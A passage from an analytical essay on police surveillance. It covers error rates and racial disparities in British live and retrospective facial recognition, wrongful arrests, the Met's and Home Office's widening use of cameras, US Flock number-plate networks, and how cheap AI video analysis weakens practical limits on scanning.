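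If one person in 1,000 is on the list, a crowd of 30,000 contains 30 listed people, and software that recognises 90 percent of them would find 27. If only one in 10,000 is listed, the crowd contains three and the software would find 2.7 on average. The number of false alerts barely changes, because nearly everyone in the crowd is unlisted either way. The software would produce five false alerts at the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, or 0.1 at the Met's recorded rate of about one in 300,000.

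| Share of crowd on the watchlist | Correct alerts, laboratory error rate | Correct alerts, recorded field rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 percent | 96 percent |

So the same software, at the same setting, can produce alerts that are correct five times in six on one street and only one time in three on another. The station trial is an extreme case. Its only alert was false, even though one false alert in over half a million faces is a lower error rate than the Met's.

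National policing standards require fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, which is a very weak requirement. It would allow almost 30 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000. Even if one passer-by in 1,000 were wanted, more than half of the people officers approached could be innocent.

The formula also applies to the use of a single watchlist for the whole of London. If the people added to a watchlist are as likely to pass the camera as those already on it, correct and false alerts rise in the same proportion, so the share that are correct stays the same. But adding someone who never comes to Croydon only creates another chance of a false match in a deployment there. A list of local suspects would produce fewer alerts, and officers would have more reason to trust each one. At the Met's current error rate the difference is small, which is probably why the force has had little reason to shorten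 the list.

### How the police mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, who is Black, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. He volunteers with Street Fathers, which patrols London streets to keep young people away from gangs. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant. The brother had been accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm and had then breached his bail.

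The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list, but they questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking what the Police National Computer held about his brother. In December 2024 the Met agreed to pay him a settlement.

People who look like somebody on the watchlist, such as close relatives, are most at risk of a false match. A higher threshold might not have prevented the false match with Thompson, because the software had correctly scored the two faces as very similar.

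His treatment also qualifies the Met's reassurance that an officer always makes the decision. The officers apparently decided, correctly, that he was probably the wrong man, but kept questioning him. Few officers will want to be responsible for letting a stranger go after an alert that he may be wanted over a serious assault. The Met says no one has ever been arrested because of a false alert from live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and they spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

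### Differences by race and sex

The 2023 laboratory tests found no statistically significant differences by race or sex in how often the Met's software recognised people or raised false alerts. In live use, eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

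Ten errors is a small sample, but eight involving Black people is a large imbalance. About 13.5 percent of Londoners are Black. If the same share of passers-by were Black, the chance of eight or more of ten random errors falling on Black people would be about one in 260,000. That comparison is unfair to the Met, because the cameras often stand in places with larger Black populations. But even if 40 percent of passers-by were Black, the chance would be only about one in 80. The imbalance would be statistically significant by the usual standard unless Black people made up about half of passers-by or more.

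The watchlist could produce these unequal errors even if the tests were right and the software is equally accurate for every group. The software can confuse a passer-by only with someone on the list, usually someone of the same race and sex. If Black men are overrepresented on the list, a Black man has more possible false matches than a white woman. Checking this would require knowing the ethnic make-up of the watchlists, but the Met deletes them within a day.

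Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested the live system in Essex, which uses software from another company, Corsight, and published their results in March 2026. Computer Weekly reported that the system was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Essex Police paused its deployments. The system was better at finding Black people who were on the watchlist, so a white offender had a better chance of walking past unnoticed. The headline of Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* was right about the bias, but could be misread as meaning that the system wrongly flagged more innocent Black people.

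If the police search equally hard for everybody but the software consistently finds a larger share of wanted Black people than of other wanted people, arrests will be unequal even though no officer chose that. This is a serious objection to the claim that cameras are fairer than hunches, even if it is hard to feel sorry for a wanted man the software recognised.

The National Physical Laboratory also tested the Corsight software and found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63 on the software's scale of 0 to 100, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. It gave no such assurance for 50, which it also tested. Essex Police chose 55. Its scientific adviser had warned against going higher, because the cameras would miss dangerous offenders, and against going below 50 except in exceptional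 circumstances. The force says its records of past alerts and arrests show no disparity, although it does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists.

### The software behind retrospective searches

The largest differences are in the software that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test in which researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The volunteer's own custody-style picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was an error.

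When the right person was there, the software was close to perfect. It put the correct face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The trouble came in the other searches, at a threshold of 0.8, where the software wrongly offered a match in:

- 0.04 percent of searches for white people;
- 4.0 percent for Asian people;
- 5.5 percent for Black people, which combines 0.4 percent for Black men and 9.9 percent for Black women.

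A search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 250 times as likely to turn up a false match as a search for a white person. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 92 percent of the people who were in the database. It also found a smaller share of Black people (87 percent) than of white people (91 percent) or Asian people (98 percent).

A false match puts the person whose custody picture comes up at risk, not the person in the search photograph, whom the police still haven't identified. The person wrongly matched was arrested at some point, perhaps years ago and perhaps without charge, and may now have to account for a crime in a town they have never visited.

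Police forces could choose between these settings. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces knew about the bias and successfully lobbied to keep the less accurate setting, because the better one gave them fewer potential suspects. This is understandable for a detective with an unsolved burglary, who isn't harmed if the fifth face on the list belongs to an innocent woman. It also illustrates why Simmons expects police to overuse methods whose burdens fall on other people.

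The database was running a 2020 version of its software, which the maker, Cognitec, had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the new software has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant demographic variation. Given what happened with the old software, police may not choose those settings. In the meantime, the Home Office relied on trained operators to catch errors and reissued their guidance, according to its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

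### Wrongful arrests

Nearly all the documented wrongful arrests come from retrospective searches, and most took place in the United States. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. Officers had run a blurred still from the shop's camera through facial recognition software, which suggested Williams's driving licence photograph. They then showed a line-up including that photograph to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen only the video and not the theft itself. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

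Three years later the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. Here too, a witness had picked the suspect from a line-up after a facial recognition search. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video did not look pregnant.

The line-up in these cases isn't independent evidence, because the software has already picked out a face very like the offender's. An honest witness who sees that face among five random strangers will probably choose it. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a search result alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

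By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, has become known since. Most of the early cases involved Black people. The known cases are very few compared with the searches American police run, but nobody knows the true number of wrongful arrests or of searches. Police often don't disclose that they used the software, and a case becomes public only if the defendant finds out and then finds a lawyer or a journalist.

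Britain had a case in January 2026, when police wrongly arrested an Asian man after a retrospective search, according to POST.

A live alert is less likely to end this way because the suspect can show the officer a passport on the spot, as Thompson did. In a retrospective case, the police may have built a file, obtained a warrant and travelled across the country before the suspect can object. An innocent person has more to fear from a retrospective search, although live facial recognition has attracted most of the protest.

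### Officer hours per arrest

The argument about saving officers' time depends on how many hours an arrest takes with and without the cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* comes closest to giving a figure. At that rate, the 173 arrests in Croydon imply about 100 hours of scanning, or a little over four hours for each of the 24 operations. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, has said a two-hour operation might bring 15 arrests. That is one every eight minutes, so he must have been describing an unusually productive operation.

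These are hours of camera time, however, and the Met did not say how many officers were on the street. If there were 15, each arrest took nearly nine officer hours, or about £440 at an assumed £50 an hour. This excludes equipment, planning and the hours officers spend at the police station after any arrest. With 15 officers, each face scanned took roughly 12 seconds of police time, far less than any manual check could take.

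Nine hours per arrest is unremarkable compared with other ways of making arrests. About one stop and search in seven leads to an arrest, so if each search takes two officers 15 minutes, they spend three and a half officer-hours searching for every arrest. But many of those arrests are for drugs found in the search itself, and officers search six people they don't arrest for each one they do, whereas officers using the cameras stop very few people by mistake.

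It is fairer to compare the cameras with visits to a wanted person's home. If a visit takes two officers an hour, including the drive, nine officer hours cover between four and five visits. The cameras save time only if police would otherwise need more visits than that to make an arrest. Knocking on the door surely takes less time when someone missed a court date last week and still lives at the same address. But the woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years, and visiting her old address would not have helped.

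The Met says that people like her would have taken up much more officer time, and it could test this from its own records by reporting how long each person had been wanted and how many times officers had already tried to find them. Without those figures, none of the 6 million hours that the Home Office expects from artificial intelligence in policing can be credited to the cameras.

### Effects on crime

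Along with the 10.5 percent fall in crime during the Croydon pilot, the Met reported a 21 percent fall in violence against women and girls. These figures lack a comparison area. They are also subject to selection effects, because police chose Croydon as a hotspot, and crime tends to fall in places chosen when it is unusually high, even without intervention.

The cameras ran for only a hundred hours, about 2 percent of the six months. If scanning caused most of the fall, either the 173 arrests removed some very prolific offenders, or people also stayed away from crime on the many days when the cameras were off. Both are possible. The second would fit the view that certainty of arrest deters crime, but only if thieves believed the cameras were running on those days too.

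The Met has also linked facial recognition to a fall in London's murder rate. In 2025 it made 1,135 arrests with the cameras, about 1 percent of all its arrests. Some of those people might well have gone on to kill somebody if they had stayed free, but a citywide change in murders would need a much larger cause.

The most ambitious study of crime rates, published by Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues in the journal *Cities* in 2024, covered 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in crime in cities whose police adopted facial recognition with changes over the same period in cities whose police did not. Serious violence and homicide fell further in the adopting cities, and the racial gap in arrests for violence did not widen.

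This is much better evidence than a before-and-after figure from one high street. But cities that buy facial recognition often make other changes at the same time, such as adding cameras and analysts, and the study recorded whether a force had the software, not how much officers used it. Nearly all of that use was retrospective. An earlier study of more than 1,000 cities, by some of the same researchers, found larger racial gaps in arrests where police used facial recognition. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since the earlier one compared different cities and the later one followed the same cities over time, but their differing results are a reason to be cautious about relying on either.

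There is little evidence on whether searches help to solve cases. New York's police said that in 2019 they ran 9,850 searches and obtained 2,510 possible matches, 68 of them in murder cases. A possible match does not necessarily solve a crime, and detectives might have identified many of these suspects anyway. In New Orleans, where police had to report their results to the city council, they ran 15 searches in the first year or so after the city allowed the technology again in 2022. Nine found nobody, three found the wrong person, and there was one arrest.

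### Arrests that might have happened anyway

The Met says that the people it arrested "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large". Some would have, but wanted people also get caught when they are stopped for speeding, commit another offence or turn up at court with a solicitor. The benefit of the cameras is the arrests that would never have happened without them, plus the earlier timing of the rest.

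If half of the 962 people would have been arrested within a year without the cameras, the police scanned about 6,200 faces for each additional arrest. If nine in ten would have been, they scanned about 31,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The press releases understandably focus on people who had been missing for ten or 20 years, so they are no guide to the typical case.

Part of the difficulty is that the police cannot observe when they would have caught someone without facial recognition. Researchers normally solve this kind of problem with a randomly chosen control group. The Met could randomly leave some of the least serious cases off its watchlists and compare how long the two groups stayed at large, but a commissioner would find that hard to justify to the victims of the offenders left off.

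It would be easier to randomise the places. The Met has thousands of eligible hotspots and visits a few hundred at most in a year. It could pick 400 that it would be equally willing to scan, choose half by lot to scan, and then compare crime and arrests in the two halves. No victim would lose anything the present system guarantees, since most hotspots get no van now. The trial would take a few hours of a statistician's time, and officers would have less freedom to decide where the vans go.

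## Whether limits last once scanning is cheap

Even if police chose which streets to scan by lot, they could drop the lottery as soon as it became inconvenient. People who want surveillance to stay costly think every legal limit has this weakness, because police can ignore a rule or interpret it generously, and a government can repeal it. But a force that needs 17 agents to follow one man around the clock needs more agents to follow a second, however it interprets the rules.

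### Why slow policing also needs a rule

That argument works for practical limits that nobody chose. Once software can do the work, police stay slow only if somebody stops them from using it. A legislature could ban the software, refuse to pay for it, or make an officer do part of the job by hand, as Iowa City proposed for traffic tickets. The next legislature can reverse any of these decisions. Deliberate inefficiency therefore seems to have the same weakness as the warrants and offence lists that its supporters distrust.

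A ban on buying cameras may be slower to undo than a ban on using them. A force that owns cameras and deletes every template can start keeping templates by changing a setting, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. A force that owns no cameras has to find the money, choose a supplier and install the equipment, which takes months and is hard to hide. This delay shrinks as equipment gets cheaper, and it nearly disappears if the cameras are already on the lamp posts and only the software is missing.

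### London, from three deployments a year to 231

Parliament passed no Act on live facial recognition in the decade after the Met first tried it, at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, so the limits on its use in London were mostly practical. Garbett counted three deployments in 2020, none in 2021, six in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. The number grew almost eightfold between 2023 and 2024 without any new legal power, because the police needed only equipment, crews and a decision to use them more often.

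The number of vans also limited how many streets a force could scan at once. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police got round this by fixing cameras to lamp posts at both ends of Croydon's high street. Officers watched the pictures remotely, which the Met said freed the vans for use elsewhere. The pilot lasted six months, and the Met kept the cameras afterwards.

In June 2026, the Met announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, two months after the High Court declined to speculate about such cameras. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that the Met plans to extend them across the city from 2027. The Met says it can move these cameras as crime moves, and that it switches them on only when officers are present.

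The need for officers nearby is now the main practical limit on scanning in London. The Met keeps officers at the scene by policy, although the software could send alerts to the nearest patrol's phones and the cameras could then run all day. This limit is therefore already a form of deliberate inefficiency, and the Met could end it without anyone else's approval.

The handheld app removed another limit. In February 2026 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, confirmed the planned trial when Garbett questioned him. The Met still stated on its website that it did not use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). Computer Weekly put the budget at about £763,000 for around 100 devices, roughly the annual cost of ten officers at £50 an hour.

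The trial began in November. CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, says the app compares each photograph with about one million custody images. That is more than 50 times as many as on the Met's longest watchlists, so the police don't have to decide beforehand whom they are looking for.

Big Brother Watch (2026) says that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of uses of the app in South Wales but make up 7 percent of the population there. Like the stop and search figures, this compares the people officers chose with the area's residents, not with the people on the street. Still, the gap is large, and it appeared in the only part of Britain where police already used the app routinely.

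When the Met confirmed the trial, Big Brother Watch objected that the force's pilots "quietly become permanent fixtures". The Croydon pilot did become permanent, though the Met announced its decision openly.

### Which limits gave way

The table compares the Met's limits at the start of operational use with those in late 2026.

| Limit | 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deployments | 3 in the year | more than 200 by early September |
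| Equipment | vans | vans, fixed cameras and a handheld trial |
| Length of watchlist | up to 2,500 people | about 18,500 people |
| People the police look for | mostly suspects in serious violence, gun and knife crime, and child sexual exploitation | also suspects in theft, drugs and fraud, and offenders under court orders |
| Similarity threshold | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Templates of people who cause no alert | immediate deletion | immediate deletion |
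| Public notice | announcements and signs | announcements and signs for live scanning, but not for the handheld app |

The limits on places, purposes and watchlist length all loosened, while the deletion rule and the match threshold held or became stricter. The Met could change any of these by itself, but it had reasons to keep the last two. In 2020 the Court of Appeal called the immediate deletion of templates crucial, so a force that stopped deleting them could expect to lose in court. No court has required a short watchlist or a list of serious crimes. A higher threshold also suits the police because it gives them fewer false alerts.

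The pattern comes from a handful of limits in one city and may be partly luck, but it suggests that a rule in a police policy lasts if a court has treated it as a condition of lawfulness, or if police have their own reasons to keep it. Litigation may also have helped tighten the rules in 2024, when the Met dropped its vaguest watchlist categories.

Police still give public notice of scanning, but it may protect people less than it appears to. Garbett says the Met has put signs so close to its cameras, outside stations and shopping centres, that people are already in view by the time they read them. The mayor also told her that police do not have to record stops, so someone the cameras flagged by mistake may have nothing to show an employer or a lawyer.

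Local politicians have had little influence over the Met's use of live facial recognition. Newham council passed a motion in January 2023 calling on the Met not to use it in the borough, but the Met used it there 31 times in the next three years. Islington passed a similar motion in 2024. Neither council has any power over the Met, which answers to the mayor and the home secretary.

In July 2026 Nottinghamshire Police described its roll-out of facial recognition as "just another tool to fight crime". The next month eight campaign groups asked the force to halt it, Collings reported. Without legislation, the decision was the force's own, so the groups had to write to it directly. British forces scanned nearly 5 million faces in a single year, about double the year before, according to Wilding and Boffey in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. The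 word "commonplace" in the title comes from internal police documents.

### Immigration enforcement

The Home Office loosened its limits on what live facial recognition can be used for faster than the Met did. Its Immigration Enforcement branch, which finds and removes people who have no right to be in Britain, published its first policy on the technology in November 2025.

- **November 2025.** The policy covered a time-limited trial at ports to find people returning to Britain in breach of a deportation order, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports* (2025).
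- **February 2026.** Version 2.0, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, added people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. It still applied only to ports.
- **October 2026.** Version 2.3 extended the technology to administrative immigration enforcement, meaning cases in which nobody need be suspected of a crime.
- **November 2026.** The Home Office was considering live scanning at transport hubs and public events, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) said that the targets might include people whose visas had run out.

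The only trials the Home Office lists took place at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin. The first scanned more than 7,500 faces over six days, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Because travellers expect checks at a ferry port, it is a bit like the airport in Hadjimatheou's argument about untargeted screening, whereas a railway station or a festival is not.

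The Home Office's use of live facial recognition widened from deportation orders to administrative cases in eleven months, without a vote in Parliament. Its *IE LFR Legal Mandate* relies on implied powers from the Immigration Act 1971, which Parliament passed decades before live facial recognition existed. Such broad powers give ministers room to widen the purposes of scanning by rewriting a policy document.

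The Home Office could answer that it did not expand its powers in secret, since it published each version, and that voters may well want it to find people who have no right to stay. The October policy also requires a specific justification for each deployment, restricted watchlists and a human decision before any enforcement action, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). These safeguards limit how officers use the cameras, but not what ministers may allow them to be used for.

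Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said that scanning for administrative breaches differs in kind from scanning for criminals. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed out that the Home Office's records of people's immigration status have contained errors. If it builds watchlists from those records, the cameras could flag people who have every right to be in the country, even when they identify them correctly. A higher similarity threshold would not help, because the mistake would be in the watchlist.

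News of the plans for stations and public events came out on 4 November 2026, the same day ministers promised new limits on police use. The policing minister had just said she would not expect police to use the cameras over a parking fine. The immigration policy suggests that such expectations do not bind for long unless they are written into an Act.

### When money is short

A shortage of money used to limit surveillance because police could not pay enough people to watch, but now it encourages them to scan faces instead. The Met said in 2025 that it would use live facial recognition up to ten times a week. Biometric Update's *London police can use live facial recognition 10 times a week* linked this to a £260 million budget shortfall and a large reduction in staff. Rowley described the future force as "smaller but more capable".

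At £50 an hour, £260 million would pay for about 3,000 officers for a year. The Met estimated in 2023 that its facial recognition software and hardware had cost £500,000. A commissioner choosing between the two will be drawn to the cameras, even without good evidence that they can do the officers' work.

The low price also helped the technology avoid scrutiny. The mayor told Garbett that the Met had never submitted a business case for live facial recognition, probably because the spending did not count as new investment. He also said that the Met does not collate deployment costs. Expensive equipment needs approval from people who can refuse the money, but cheap equipment may come out of an existing budget. National funding adds to the pressure on limits. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition,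 according to Computer Weekly.

All this counts against deliberate inefficiency that uses up officers' time. If Parliament required two extra officers at every camera, the rule would be hardest to meet when police chiefs were cutting staff, and they would have a sympathetic case for dropping it. A rule limiting scanning to a short list of serious offences should be easier to defend, because police would scan less and so save money when budgets were tight.

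### Number-plate cameras in the United States

Americans have more experience with a cheap scanning network. In 2025 Flock's cameras were in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states, according to My Privacy Blog. They make 20 billion scans a month, an average of about 70 for each of the country's roughly 285 million registered vehicles. The cameras also record features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, so police can look for a car without knowing its plate number.

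The company deletes most of this data after 30 days unless a customer or state law sets a different period. A log records each search and the officer's reason. These are among the safeguards Lehman recommended, so the record of misuse is a fair test of them.

The Kansas police chief who stalked his former girlfriend ran 228 searches on her and her new partner in about four months, entering false reasons such as a missing child. The log recorded every search, and investigators later used it to work out what he had done. But for months nobody with the authority to stop him looked at the entries, which is the weakness Fox saw in audit logs.

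Other searches broke no rule that the officer's own department recognised. In May 2025 an officer in a Texas sheriff's department searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, and gave as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal, and the towns that had paid for them had no say in the search. A town can strictly limit its own officers' searches and still supply data to a department that has no limits.

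Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, call accountability procedures without real enforcement "symbolic safeguards". They compared six systems, including Britain's facial recognition vans and Flock's system, and found weak enforcement in democracies as well as autocracies. They also argue that systems split among many bodies can escape oversight because no single body is responsible, which fits the Texas search. But they studied only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information was available, so their findings can't show how often safeguards fail.

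### The Norfolk case

In principle, a court could set a limit that tightens as a network grows. In Norfolk, Virginia, Lee Schmidt, a retired veteran, sued over the city's 176 Flock cameras. They had recorded his car 526 times between mid-February and early July, or about four times a day, according to *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025). They recorded his fellow plaintiff, Crystal Arrington, 849 times in roughly the same period, though police suspected neither of them of anything.

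In 2024 a state judge in Norfolk ruled that prosecutors could not use Flock data obtained without a warrant against a man accused of robbery. But in 2026 a federal judge rejected Schmidt's claim, finding that the 176 cameras, which stood in 75 clusters, were far too few to capture all of anybody's movements. Coin Center, an American research group that works on cryptocurrency policy, reports that Schmidt's case is on appeal.

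The federal judge warned that with more and better cameras "the constitutional balancing could conceivably tip the other way". On that reasoning, the limit would get stronger as the city added cameras, because each one would help the next plaintiff's case. But the judge did not say how many cameras would be too many, and somebody would have to sue again to find out. By then the police would have years of investigations that depended on the cameras, and other courts might have treated the first ruling as general approval.

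Coin Center fears that limits on surveillance will not last, because those in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 did not. The act makes American banks report certain transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld it while its scope was fairly modest, and that ruling made later, much broader versions look constitutional too. Reporting of cash transactions also expanded without any change to the rule, because the government set the threshold at $10,000 in the early 1970s and has never raised it for inflation. The original threshold was worth nearly $80,000 in today's money, so banks now report many transactions that would once have been too small to count. A legislature that capped watchlists or scans would do better to choose a number that still limits police as scanning gets cheaper.

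### Cities that cancelled

The American cases also include limits that worked. Austin, Texas, let its contract with Flock lapse in June 2025 after residents objected. In August an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state, although Illinois law restricted sharing such data for immigration enforcement. Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, switched off its cameras and ended its contract. When Flock put some of the cameras back up, the city covered them with plastic bags. Flagstaff, Arizona, ended its contract in December 2025, and Santa Cruz and Mountain View in California followed early in 2026.

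Unlike Newham's council, these councils paid for the cameras and so could end their use. Many American contracts also run for only a year or two, so a council has to vote again to keep the cameras. Opponents in Austin could therefore succeed by making renewal embarrassing, without having to win a campaign for abolition. In Croydon, by contrast, the cameras stayed unless the Met decided to remove them.

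How long a limit lasts depends on what happens if nobody acts. If the power to scan expires unless elected politicians renew it, those who want to keep scanning have to act, whereas objectors have to stop a pilot that continues by default. This applies to both legal limits and deliberate inefficiency, and automatic expiry is easy to arrange.

Even 100 cancellations would be only 2 percent of the communities that use Flock, and a driver from Evanston still passes cameras in the next suburb. Richmond, Virginia, paid Flock over $1 million in little more than a year and then extended its contract despite opposition from some residents, according to Live Science's *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities*. Johnson City, Tennessee, signed a ten-year contract for $8 million in 2025, so its next councils will have little opportunity to reconsider.

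Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's camera contract in May 2025. The mayor then kept the cameras running under an extension priced just below $500,000, the threshold for council approval. As in London, a low price meant the technology could be used without the approval of people who might have refused it. Requiring a vote based on the number of people scanned, rather than the amount spent, would close that gap.

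### Software that watches the footage

Until recently, police could collect far more video than anyone could watch. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019) noted that nobody looks at most stored video, and that people watching screens lose concentration after about 20 minutes. So police in a city with thousands of cameras could still know fairly little about its residents.

In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), also published by the ACLU, Stanley estimated that an AI model could analyse an hour of video for about 10 cents. He also cited the technologist Simon Willison's calculation that a model could go through the 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68. Models have become cheaper and better since then. In June 2026 the security expert Schneier pointed out that people can now ask a model questions about footage in plain language.

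At 10 cents an hour per camera, a city could have software analyse 1,000 cameras around the clock for $876,000 a year. Paying people $20 an hour to watch them, with one person per camera, would cost about $175 million. If the software cost 25 times as much, the city would pay about $22 million a year, which few cities would do. So the price of software still affects whether a city would analyse all its cameras all the time.

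The price of scanning hardly matters when police search footage after an event. The Moscow police looking for Nikolay Glukhin, the man with the cardboard figure, asked for more than seven hours of video from one station. Software could have analysed it for 73 cents at Stanley's price, or for less than $20 at 25 times that price. Police no longer have to do most of the work that used to make them ask whether a case was worth the trouble.

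Cheap analysis also weakens some of the limits that have lasted in London. The Met deletes templates immediately, but it may keep the video for up to 31 days. Running that video through the software again could produce new templates of everyone in it, so the rule on what police may do with stored video is now about as important as the rule on deletion. Rowley wants the Met to use more AI analysis of ordinary security cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Those cameras are numerous, and the deletion rule for live facial recognition does not apply to them.

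Rules that name a particular technology are also easier to get round. An officer barred from searching for a face could ask the software for a tall man with a limp and a yellow rucksack, then follow him from camera to camera, which may identify him just as surely. The British framework will cover technologies similar to facial recognition. How well it prevents such workarounds will depend largely on whether Parliament defines those technologies by how they work or by what they let police find out.

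The same software could make legal limits easier to enforce. British forces run so many retrospective searches that checking each one by hand would take about 40 inspectors. A program could check every logged search for a few pounds and pass the unusual ones to a person. A simple program would have been enough in the Kansas case, because the chief kept looking up the same two people and giving different reasons. Software like this would make oversight cheap, as it has surveillance, but only if someone outside the force holds the logs and has the power to act on them.
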